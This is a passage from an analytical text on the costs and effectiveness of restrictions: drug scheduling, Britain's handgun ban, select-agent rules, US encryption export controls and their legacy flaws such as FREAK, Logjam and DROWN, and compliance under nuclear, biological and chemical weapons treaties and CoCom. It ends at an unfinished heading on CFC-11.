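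Reforms have been piecemeal. Nutt's *Illegal drugs laws* proposed that Britain move cannabis to Schedule 2, which includes heroin. In 2018 Britain did this for cannabis-based medicines but left psilocybin and LSD in Schedule 1. In the United States, the HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025 lets some scientists already registered with the DEA begin studying a Schedule I drug after giving notice, without waiting for a new registration.

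### British pistol shooters

Under Britain's handgun ban, ordinary members of target-shooting clubs could not get a licence after 1997, however long they waited. They could still use air pistols and muzzle-loaders, and handguns stayed legal in Northern Ireland, but Olympic pistol shooters from the rest of the UK had to train abroad. The government later gave special permission for some competitions, including the 2012 London Olympics, and for a small elite squad to train in Britain.

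Owners received compensation that covered the value of their guns but not the value of the sport to them. Economists can estimate the value of a pastime from what people spend to keep it up. For example, if a shooter pays £1,500 a year for trips to a range in Belgium, shooting is worth at least that much to him. Economists cannot use this method to estimate what the sport was worth to those who gave it up, who may have cared less or had less money.

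The first of two laws passed in 1997 would have burdened target shooters less by letting them keep small-calibre .22 pistols at secure licensed clubs, but the second banned those too. As in the earlier worked example comparing a ban with a licence, the second law should be judged by how much more harm it prevented than locked storage at clubs would have.

Supporters of the ban have a good reply to the claim that it punished the innocent, which is that the man who killed 16 children and their teacher at Dunblane owned his handguns legally. A ban closes that legal route to handguns, which policing the underground market could not do. But licensed gun owners committed mass shootings in Cumbria in 2010 and Plymouth in 2021 with weapons that remained legal, and the before-and-after evidence leaves the handgun ban's effect on gun crime as a whole unclear.

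### Rules that cost lawful users less

Storing pistols at clubs is one way to match a restriction to the risk. The select-agent programme adopted the same principle more broadly. It had applied the same controls to every agent on its list, including some that would make poor weapons, until a 2010 executive order required officials to identify the most dangerous ones. These "Tier 1" agents now require extra barriers, intrusion alarms and continuing checks on staff. Luiggi reported in *Newly blacklisted pathogens* that the change also removed some red tape for scientists working on other agents.

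Tiers help only if officials are willing to move items down as well as up. Wells and colleagues found that the government had changed the Tier 1 list only twice, adding an agent each time, and had published no criteria for removing one. An official who downgrades a pathogen gets little credit for the research that follows but would take the blame for an attack.

Exemptions can free harmless work from regulation. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention can exclude weakened strains and modified toxins from the select agent rules on request. In *Review of Requests to Exclude Attenuated Strains of Select Agents*, Smith, Gangadharam and colleagues reviewed the requests it received between 2003 and 2017. Berger and colleagues warn, however, that documenting an exemption can take a lot of administrative work.

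A government can also pay for compliance. The people Berger and colleagues consulted said it matters a great deal whether money for guards and paperwork comes from a separate budget or a research grant. They also suggested moving the administration from scientists to a central safety office, and giving the regulator enough staff to answer questions quickly and inspect consistently. Faster and more consistent answers should also reduce overcompliance, because people who know what the rules allow can work closer to the limit. When laboratories no longer wanted to keep regulated collections, the select-agent programme tried to place them elsewhere so that curators would not destroy them.

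Governments can give permission to an institution instead of to each project, as Britain does for heroin in hospitals, or let researchers start work once they have given notice, as the HALT Fentanyl Act does. The International Narcotics Control Board encourages governments to use simplified controls for medicines in emergencies, when a patient cannot wait for an export permit.

Some of these changes would reduce security by almost nothing. Casman's example was a rule that made scientists record the exact volume of a sample even when they moved drops of it between containers in the same laboratory. The rule did little to prevent theft because bacteria multiply, so a thief could take a trace too small to notice and grow more. Other changes involve a trade-off between security and research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* notes that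 registering laboratories would help with planning but add relatively little security, whereas licensing facilities and staff might add more security but slow work on vaccines and public health.

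## The documentary record on encryption and hacking-tool controls

Encryption software gives inspectors much less to examine than a licensed anthrax laboratory, where they can count the vials, because a copy of the software can cross a border over a phone line. The United States nevertheless restricted its export for decades. Laws, court rulings and official reports record how the restrictions worked. Later technical papers report measurements of a weakness that the restrictions had left in websites and that was still there some 15 years after the government relaxed them.

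### Keys, munitions and the 40-bit limit

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. An eavesdropper can try every possible key. A key of n bits (binary digits) has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number to try.

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that in January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using one $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. Trying all 1.1 trillion keys would have taken 15 days. A 56-bit key, the length used in the U.S. government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), has 65,536 times as many possible values, so the same machine would have needed about 2,750 years to try them all.

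US law treated most encryption products as munitions, and a company needed the State Department's permission to export them. The department had no deadline for its licensing decisions, and no court could review them. The Commerce Department ran a second list, for dual-use goods, with easier licensing rules. It had to decide on applications within 120 days and consider whether foreign buyers could get an equivalent elsewhere.

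From 1992, companies could move mass-market software to the less restrictive export-control list by limiting its encryption keys to 40 bits. The committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

The rules had many exemptions. Banks could use strong encryption, and the foreign subsidiaries of American firms usually could too. The strict rules did not cover products that only checked passwords or detected tampering. Inside the United States, anyone could make, sell and use encryption of any strength.

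Officials told the committee that they wanted the controls to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad and to let them see and influence what companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would be able to read less foreign traffic in the long run. Because policymakers had expected encryption to spread anyway, its spread does not show that the policy failed.

### Clipper, PGP and *Bernstein*

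Export controls did little to keep encryption from criminals inside the United States. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would strongly encrypt phone calls and data but let the police decrypt them with a court order. The government called this "escrowed" encryption because official agents would hold the keys. Civil liberties groups, technology companies and scientists objected that it would make mass surveillance easier, and the administration had given up on the chip by 1996.

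Clipper was voluntary for private users. The National Research Council committee also considered a ban on all encryption without escrow and thought it would be largely unenforceable. People could encrypt a message with their own program before putting it through an escrowed device, or download strong programs from foreign websites. Prosecutors might struggle to prove that a file was encrypted, since compressed data can look much the same.

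These are good reasons to think a determined criminal would have kept access. The committee did not estimate how many criminals would have used an escrowed phone simply because it was the phone they had.

Meanwhile, programmers were testing the export rules. In 1994 officials decided that a textbook containing complete encryption programs could be exported freely, but the same programs on a diskette needed a special licence. The criminal investigation of Philip Zimmermann over PGP ended in 1996 without charges, so no court decided whether he had broken the law.

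Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued after the State Department told him he had to register as an arms dealer and get a licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code, the form in which people write programs, is speech that the First Amendment protects. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, in August 1997 she barred the government from enforcing its rules against anyone who used, discussed or published Snuffle. Two weeks later she suspended that order while the government appealed.

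A panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco upheld her decision in May 1999. Judge Fletcher wrote that the rules required scientists to get permission before publishing, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing. The case put pressure on the government but left no binding appeals ruling against the controls.

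The executive branch did most of the relaxing of export controls on encryption. In November 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. For the next two years companies could export 56-bit products on certain conditions. The administration hoped this would encourage them to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. Congress considered going further in 1999, and a Senate committee approved one bill, but the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records no further action on it.

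The administration announced a much broader relaxation that September, and it took effect on 14 January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes the controls that remained: a government review of products before sale, reports after export, and licences for selling strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern". The new rules made exports to ordinary customers much easier but still restricted sales to the buyers intelligence agencies cared about most.

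In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan cite this history as a reason for caution about restricting AI. They note that encryption later made online banking and shopping possible, which is evidence that v, the value of a lawful use, can be far higher than officials expect when they write a rule.

### What foreigners could get elsewhere

The export controls targeted foreigners whose messages American agencies wanted to read. Critics said these people could get strong encryption from other countries, and counted the products available there to prove it.

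*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) identified 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, using mailing-list requests and web searches. At least 167 used ciphers with keys longer than 56 bits. The total had grown by 149 in about a year and a half, although some of that growth may reflect more searching. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the study.

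Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the survey in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* and found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. About 44% of the foreign products were free. Both teams regarded their totals as lower bounds, and few products appeared in both surveys, so the fall from 805 to 546 does not mean encryption had become harder to get.

Schneier and colleagues write that the 1999 survey showed export restrictions "did nothing to reduce" the availability of encryption products around the world. A count of products cannot establish that, because it leaves out the products that foreigners would have had if American companies had been free to sell them, and it does not measure how many people used each product.

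The National Research Council committee paid more attention to whether people would use encryption. Most foreign encryption products were separate programs that people had to install and learn. Very few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose software, and a joint study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, found none that did. People are much more likely to use encryption that comes with their email program or browser. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, so a limit on their products affected many users.

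The committee concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption to a "nontrivial" extent. It also noted that few Americans used encryption, even though they were free to, so much of the low use abroad must have had some other cause, such as a lack of interest in security. The United States is only a rough comparison group, because the export rules also weakened products sold at home.

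Quality was another obstacle. The committee read material on several foreign products and found serious weaknesses. One British program accepted keys of a single character, and the manual for another product suggested that a man named Bill might use "billbum". The committee doubted that American stand-alone products were any better. Both product surveys also found foreign and American products similar in quality, but Schneier and colleagues relied on marketing material, which is unlikely to mention flaws. Most customers had no good way to test what they were getting, like the gun buyers in Chicago who could not fire a weapon before paying.

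A determined foreigner could get encryption quickly and often for free, although it was less convenient than a built-in feature and might not be secure. The committee thought the controls had worked reasonably well for hardware but less well for software, and that they could not contain the underlying knowledge. Economic theory would predict this pattern.

Schneier and colleagues used their survey mainly to oppose backdoors, hidden access that a government might require companies to build into their products. They argued that anyone worried about a backdoor in an American product could switch to a foreign one. Developers can also move. When TrueCrypt's anonymous developers abandoned the disk-encryption program in 2014, at least three groups in different countries continued it under other names.

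They concede that a backdoor would catch criminals who are too careless or lazy to switch, but they expect the police to catch them anyway. They give no evidence for that expectation, which matters because careless criminals may do much of the harm. Careful criminals can also choose a service that police can hack, as EncroChat's customers did.

### Weaker products for lawful users

Americans could legally use strong encryption, but they often got the export version. Netscape's boxed web browser had strong encryption, but the version on the internet used 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it. Downloading was easier, so far more Americans had the weak version. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module. American customers could replace it, but the National Research Council committee expected many not to bother.

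Writing a second version was fairly cheap, but marketing, supporting and maintaining two versions cost much more. Because American technology companies also made about half their sales abroad, many found it simplest to sell everyone the weaker product.

Some companies also removed more cryptography than the rules required. One told the committee that it had taken all cryptography out of a product, including features that verified users, although the strict rules exempted those features. Most websites that distributed Kerberos, a system for verifying users on a network, removed the code that its checks relied on. As far as the committee knew, nobody had asked the government for a formal decision on whether a version that could verify users but not hide messages would be exempt.

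In one case reported to the committee, intruders broke into an office that provided customer support in China for a large multinational company and apparently copied its computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made it hard to install because a Chinese company owned the site.

Foreign competitors gained from the controls. Hoffman and colleagues quote a 1998 report from a US government advisory committee about Brokat, a German company that offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Brokat took half of the European market for internet banking software and then expanded into other online commerce. American companies lost those sales, but European banks got better security, so lawful users as a whole lost less than American companies did. The controls also helped to create the kind of foreign supplier that would make them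 less effective.

### Export ciphers that outlived the export rules

When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers first agree on how to encrypt the connection. In the 1990s, engineers included deliberately weak "export-grade" options in the standards for this step so that American products could comply with US export rules. After 2000 nobody needed these options, but many servers kept accepting them so that old software would still work.

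In 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, which tricked some browsers into accepting 512-bit export keys for RSA, a public-key system. Such systems need much longer keys than ordinary ciphers because attackers can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every key. A single modern server can break a 512-bit RSA key in about four days.

A few months later came Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of agreeing on keys, called Diffie–Hellman. FREAK depended on mistakes in particular programs, but Logjam used a flaw in the standard itself. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, explain how an attacker who can intercept a connection carries it out:

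1. The browser asks the server for normal encryption, and the attacker changes the request to ask for the export-grade kind.
2. The server replies with a weak 512-bit prime number and signs it. The signature does not cover the type of encryption, so the attacker can relabel the reply as normal, and the browser accepts it.
3. The attacker works out the secret key from the weak numbers, and can then read or alter everything that follows.

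Most of the calculation in the third step depends only on the prime, so the step would be slow if every server used its own. But 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same prime. After a week of preparation for that prime, the team could break a connection in about 70 seconds.

In a March 2015 scan of the web, 8.4% of the 539,000 secure sites among the million most popular domains were vulnerable, or about 45,000 sites. For all secure web servers with certificates that browsers trust, the paper reporting the scan gives 3.4% in one place and 4.9% in another.

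*DROWN* describes an attack, announced in 2016, that affected more servers. An attacker records about 1,000 modern connections and can decrypt one of them by sending probes to a server that uses the same RSA key and still accepts SSLv2, an obsolete standard with a 40-bit export option. The calculation took under eight hours on rented computers and cost $440. The researchers found that 33% of all secure web servers were vulnerable, and 22% of those with trusted certificates. The total was high partly because organisations often reuse keys, so an old mail server could expose a well-run website.

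These figures count vulnerable servers, and there is no reliable estimate of how many people lost anything. The export rules were also only one cause of the vulnerability. Engineers could have removed the weak options at any time after 2000, and *DROWN* also relied on other faults in SSLv2. But the weak options existed because of the rules, and they continued to expose lawful users long after any intelligence benefit had ended.

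### States that made their ciphers and states that bought them

The National Research Council committee accepted that export controls could not keep strong encryption from major powers, which generally designed their own. Smaller governments and companies were more likely to buy theirs, because turning published knowledge into a secure product is difficult.

The history of Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments around the world, shows how much it could matter whether a government made its own ciphers or bought them. In 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that American and West German intelligence agencies had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies rigged many of its machines so that they could read customers' messages. The Soviet Union and China, which made their own ciphers, were never customers.

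Claim 3, that states keep access, was therefore true of the great powers. Many other governments had encryption that protected them from their neighbours but not from the United States. The company's customers did not know it was a chokepoint.

Crypto AG also shows a weakness in the product surveys, which would count a rigged machine as an alternative equal to a sound one. Switzerland was the fifth-largest foreign source of encryption products in 1999. In 1996 the National Research Council committee noted that opponents of strong encryption could flood the internet with free programs containing hidden means of access. A buyer who knew this might well have hesitated over an unfamiliar foreign product.

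### How much the delay was worth

The government's best argument for export controls was that delaying the spread of encryption helped intelligence gathering. If the controls kept a hostile government or a terrorist group from encrypting its messages for five more years, American agencies could keep reading them during that time. Supporters pointed out in 1996 that much of the foreign traffic the agencies intercepted was unencrypted.

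Outsiders cannot easily check how much the controls helped intelligence agencies. The agencies keep their successes secret so that targets do not change their habits, and the officials who know about them usually want to keep the controls. Even a complete list of useful intercepts would not show how many depended on the controls, since some targets would have neglected encryption without them.

Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had security clearances, so it could examine more of the evidence than most critics could. Those 13 concluded that people could debate the policy sensibly without the classified details. The committee recommended relaxing the controls progressively but not abolishing them. It accepted that they had helped intelligence gathering, although it expected this benefit to decline. This is fairly good evidence that the benefit was real, but it doesn't show the size of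 B, the harm that the controls prevented.

The later security flaws make the calculation harder. Suppose that each year for five years, the controls produced intelligence worth 10 units and did 6 units of harm to lawful users, for a net gain of 20. If leftover export ciphers caused 25 units of harm over the following 15 years, the policy would have been a mistake, but nobody could have known that at the time.

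Intelligence agencies also had other ways to read messages after encryption spread. Adrian and colleagues estimated that a state could plausibly break 1,024-bit Diffie–Hellman, which was widely used and twice the export length. Preparing for a single common prime would have let it eavesdrop on 18% of popular secure websites. They found that leaked NSA documents were consistent with the agency having done something like this. If so, the agencies lost less from the relaxation of 2000 than they had feared, and would have gained less from keeping the controls longer.

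### Intrusion software and the people who report flaws

In 2013 the roughly 40 member states of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to restrict another kind of software, this time mainly to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. The members agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods, and each state then controls those goods under its own laws.

The new entries concerned "intrusion software", which roughly meant software that evades a computer's defences to extract data or make a program behave in a way its designers did not intend. Members agreed to control the tools for creating, delivering and operating such software, and the technology for developing it.

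That last part caused most of the problems. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a program made in another country. To convince the company that made it, she may need to send working code that exploits the flaw and explain how she wrote it. A spyware company would send its customers much the same information. The wording defined the technology by what it could do, regardless of why someone was sending it, so she might need an export licence to report the flaw.

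Katie Moussouris served on the American technical expert group that renegotiated the Wassenaar control. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, an article opposing the 2026 order on AI models, she writes that the control's language inadvertently covered vulnerability disclosure and the response to attacks in progress, and threatened "catastrophic delays for defenders". Wassenaar members agreed to exempt both activities in 2017, four years after adopting the control.

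Moussouris knows the negotiations well, but she was also campaigning for a particular outcome, and she does not say how many reports the control delayed. It may have delayed few in the United States, where the Commerce Department proposed a rule in 2015, shelved it after security companies and researchers objected, and adopted a version only after the exemptions existed. Researchers in countries that adopted the control sooner had more reason to worry.

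Spyware companies could often get export licences, and buyers did not need to evade the rules when the exporting state approved the sale. Italy gave the spyware maker Hacking Team a broad export licence and revoked it in 2016, the year after leaked documents exposed the company's dealings with repressive governments. Israel is not a member of Wassenaar but largely follows its lists, and its defence ministry licensed NSO Group's sales of the phone spyware Pegasus to foreign governments.

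This is an unusual form of unequal compliance, because both sides could obey the law. A company with a large government contract can pay lawyers and wait for a licence, while a researcher who reports a flaw for little or no money may give up. The exemptions removed much of that imbalance without weakening the control much, since a company selling Pegasus could hardly claim to be reporting a flaw to the phone's maker. The exemptions did nothing to make governments refuse more licences.

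### Britain and the European Union

The dispute in Europe has mostly concerned access to messages and stored files. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering new British users its strongest encryption for cloud backups, after the government reportedly ordered it to provide access to encrypted data. Ordinary customers lost a protection that people in most other countries kept. A careful criminal in Britain could still encrypt files with another program before uploading them, a workaround that the National Research Council committee described in 1996. But the police would gain access to the backups of criminals who didn't think to do this.

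In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to look for images of child sexual abuse, even in encrypted messages. A service could comply by scanning pictures on the user's phone before encrypting them. The European Parliament wanted to exclude encrypted services. In November 2025 the member states agreed on a negotiating position that dropped compulsory scanning but would let companies continue to scan voluntarily.

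## Compliance records of states under arms treaties and export regimes

Arms treaties test Claim 3, that states keep access to what a rule forbids, more directly than the encryption case does, because a state that joins a treaty has promised to go without the weapons it bans. Most governments that used strong encryption had never promised to go without it.

A state can keep a banned weapon by being exempt from the ban, refusing to join it, joining and later withdrawing, or staying in and cheating. Only cheating violates the ban, but people who argue about bans often count all four together.

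The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep theirs. The other members promise never to acquire any. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined in 1985, cheated, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb in 2006. The totals below come from estimates for January 2026 by SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm.

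| Position under the NPT | States | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Russia, United States, China, France, United Kingdom | 11,677 |
| Never joined | India, Pakistan, Israel | 450 |
| Withdrew | North Korea | 60 |

The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons hold about 96% of the world's warheads. In return, they promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but they have kept that promise poorly. According to SIPRI, all nine nuclear-armed states strengthened their arsenals in 2025, and the world total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads.

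### Kennedy's forecast and the nuclear treaty

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, US President John Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He thought a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25.

More than 60 years later, nine states have nuclear weapons. The difference between that number and Kennedy's forecast is a poor measure of the NPT's effect, because he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and had reason to make the alternative sound frightening.

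More states could have built nuclear weapons than have done so. SIPRI notes that every state with a civilian nuclear industry can produce the material for a bomb. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all worked towards nuclear weapons and stopped, and South Africa built six and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for their defence, and American pressure probably did at least as much as the treaty to stop them.

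The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance by inspecting the nuclear material that members declare, so it can miss what they leave out. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, and they learned how large it was only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency has since gained wider powers, but only in countries that agree to them.

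Inspections can also end. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 to stop Iran from getting a bomb, but SIPRI concludes that the attacks undermined that goal by ending the IAEA's continuous monitoring. Al-Ahed News, a Lebanese outlet linked to Hezbollah, reports in *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* that the agency's board later voted 23 to three to refer Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to meet its inspection obligations.

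A member may leave the NPT if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* quotes a parliamentary spokesman saying that the treaty "has brought us no benefit" and had not protected Iran from nuclear powers. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense debate in November 2026. Later that month, the Bulgarian news site Vesti reported that parliament was ready to pass a withdrawal law but was waiting for a decision from Iran's leaders. Officials still say that Iran does not want a bomb, but reduced monitoring gives other governments less reason to believe them.

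### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a contractor to a European uranium-enrichment company and took the company's designs to Pakistan. Pakistan had not joined the NPT, so using the designs did not violate the treaty.

From the late 1980s, Khan and a group of businessmen sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. They bought or made parts in several countries, including Malaysia, Switzerland and South Africa, and shipped many of them through Dubai. Much of the equipment also had civilian uses, so an exporter or customs officer who saw one shipment might notice nothing wrong. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying parts to Libya. Libya renounced its weapons programme two months later. In early 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television, and the government pardoned him.

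This was large-scale diversion, and it went on for well over a decade. The customers did less well than the suppliers. Libya paid for years without getting a working plant, and Iran has no known weapon. North Korea has nuclear weapons, but it probably did not need Khan's help to build the first ones. SIPRI reports that North Korea has produced plutonium for its weapons in its own reactor and is only believed to be producing highly enriched uranium, which is what Khan's technology was meant to make.

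A state that bought equipment still needed engineers who could make it work. But Khan sold Iran a start on a programme that other governments have spent more than 20 years trying to stop. Preventing that sale would have been very valuable, even though Iran never built a bomb.

### Biological weapons without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has 190 members but no inspectors to check their compliance. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

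The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of its three depositary governments. Soon after signing, it created Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian medical and biotechnology enterprise while secretly working on weapons. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the wider Soviet programme.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States rejected this explanation, but some Western scientists found it plausible. A senior scientist from Biopreparat defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, and American and British experts who visited Biopreparat's laboratories in 1991 left suspicious. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation of the Biological Weapons Convention in 1992. American and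 Russian scientists later showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

So for 13 years, a fatal accident and a public accusation did not settle whether one of the treaty's main sponsors was cheating. Meanwhile the United States, which had given up its biological weapons in 1969, appears to have kept its promise. This is Beccaria's complaint applied to states, since only the honest one disarmed. The imbalance did less damage than it might have because the United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons, which kept D (the harm from being unable to defend oneself) small.

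Negotiators spent much of the 1990s trying to add inspections to the convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. The objection has some force, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons and a dangerous laboratory can be small. But Biopreparat was enormous, and regular visits would have made it much harder to hide. SIPRI reports that the latest talks on strengthening the convention were deadlocked over procedure at the end of 2025.

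### What Syria and Russia declared

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members and its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declare their weapons, and inspectors verify the destruction of those weapons and visit commercial chemical plants. On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last munition in any declared stockpile, and the OPCW (2023) confirmed this the same day. Declared stockpiles include only the weapons that governments report having.

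Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a nerve-agent attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes. It declared weapons at 26 locations. By 2014 inspectors had verified the destruction of the declared stockpile, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*, yet President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons. OPCW investigators confirmed several of these attacks, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, a penalty they had never imposed before.

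After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*, a record of a Security Council meeting in January 2026, reports that more than 100 further sites may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. By then, inspectors had visited 23 sites and thought that Syria might have been required to declare at least two locations. At that rate, 100 sites would include about nine such sites, but the 23 were not a random sample, and inspectors had not yet reached several high-priority places.

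In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of hidden chemical bombs and rockets, as the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports. Syria destroyed 42 munitions in August, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. Inspectors had suspected for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but they could not search properly until the government changed.

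Disarmament under the convention still weakened Assad's chemical arsenal, though it did not end his access to chemical weapons. In most of the later attacks, his forces used chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that countries may keep. They used nerve agents, which are deadlier and had made up much of his stockpile, far less often.

Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile in 2017. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (November 2026), Britain accused Russian operatives of using a Novichok nerve agent on British soil in 2018, in an attack that led to the death of Dawn Sturgess. It also said that the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a related agent in 2020 and "highly likely" killed with another toxin in 2024, and that Russian troops are using riot control agents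 in Ukraine.

Russia denies such accusations, and Britain is an ally of Ukraine and was itself the victim of the 2018 attack. OPCW laboratories confirmed the nerve agents used in 2018 and 2020, but the organisation did not name the culprit. Its experts also confirmed a riot control agent at battlefield sites in Ukraine. Police may lawfully use such agents, but armies may not use them as a method of warfare, so whether this was a violation depends largely on who released the agent. Ukraine investigated and blamed Russia, and Britain has asked the OPCW to identify those responsible.

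A system of declarations and site visits can find and destroy the tonnes of poison an army needs, but it has little chance of finding, in a security service's laboratory, the few vials an assassin needs. These checks are also at risk because late payments, especially by the United States, have left the OPCW short of money. Its director-general warned in October 2026 that it might have to cut back core activities, including its work in Syria.

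### A cult with a nerve agent

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement with trained scientists and a lot of money, made the nerve agent sarin in the early 1990s. Its members used it to kill eight people in Matsumoto in 1994. In March 1995 they killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo underground and injured many others. The group's earlier attempts to use biological weapons had caused no known deaths.

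The group had more money and expertise than most terrorists but used its weapons poorly. Members prepared the Tokyo attack in a hurry because they expected a police raid. If they had been more competent, they could have killed far more people on a crowded train.

The Aum case is a weak test of whether determined criminals can get around bans, though people often cite it as proof that they can. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not come into force until 1997, and Japan passed a specific law against making sarin only after the Tokyo attack. The police were also reluctant to investigate a registered religion. Like the case of Larry Wayne Harris and his plague bacteria, the Aum case shows what a dangerous person could do before there were adequate laws against it. It also suggests that making a weapon work is in itself a serious obstacle for small groups.

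### CoCom and the propeller machines

Parties to the weapons conventions promise to give something up themselves, whereas members of the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) promised to withhold goods from others. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used CoCom from 1949 to 1994 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. The bloc had promised nothing, so only the sellers had commitments to comply with. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains that NATO's strategy relied on having better technology than its opponents, which committed the alliance to controlling exports.

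CoCom was a "gentlemen's agreement" without a treaty. Members met in Paris, agreed on lists of goods and enforced them through their own laws. Kennedy said in 1963 that there was always pressure to dilute the list, but that NATO members generally observed it. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, likewise think CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the list was short.

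Discipline weakened during the thaw in East–West relations in the 1970s. Members could ask for an exception if an item no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to have a military use, and exceptions rose into the thousands each year. Some members ignored the rules altogether. The Japanese firm Toshiba Machine had refused to sell the Soviets advanced milling machines, but it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment, which meant that its refusal lost it business without keeping such equipment from the Soviets.

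Toshiba and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied machines that reached a Leningrad shipyard, where the Soviets used them to make quieter submarine propellers. American analysts noticed the new propellers in 1987. The scandal improved compliance. According to a study for the National Academies nearly three years later, Japan appeared committed to far stricter controls than it had ever had.

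By the early 1980s, the Soviet Union had about 1,000 agents of the KGB, its security service, working to steal foreign technology. A CIA official said in 1982 that intelligence operations had supplied about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviets had. Like the survey of armed prisoners, that figure leaves out anything they wanted but failed to get.

Officials tried to measure the delay. Maurice Mountain, who had run export controls at the Defense Department, estimated in 1978 that the controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 in the mid-1980s. If that lead shrank steadily, it would have been about nine years in 1978, nearly twice Mountain's upper figure. The two estimates may have covered different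 products, but the size of the lead is still very uncertain, and the controls accounted for only part of it.

Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet economy held the country back more than CoCom did. Factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to try anything new, and by the time engineers had copied a Western plant, Western technology had advanced. One group of managers made British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and the number of turns. Lind and Mastanduno wrote to question American chip controls on China, but they accept that CoCom plausibly contributed to the delay and cite the economist Philip Hanson's judgement that it was "probably" an important constraint.

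They also think that restrictions at a chokepoint work best at first, before the target adapts and the suppliers start to disagree. CoCom's list of controlled goods tended to grow, partly because members of Congress attacked officials over any sale that seemed to help the Soviet military. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. When the United States extended its sanctions over a Soviet gas pipeline to European companies, European governments told the companies to honour their contracts despite the embargo.

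### Air samples and CFC-11
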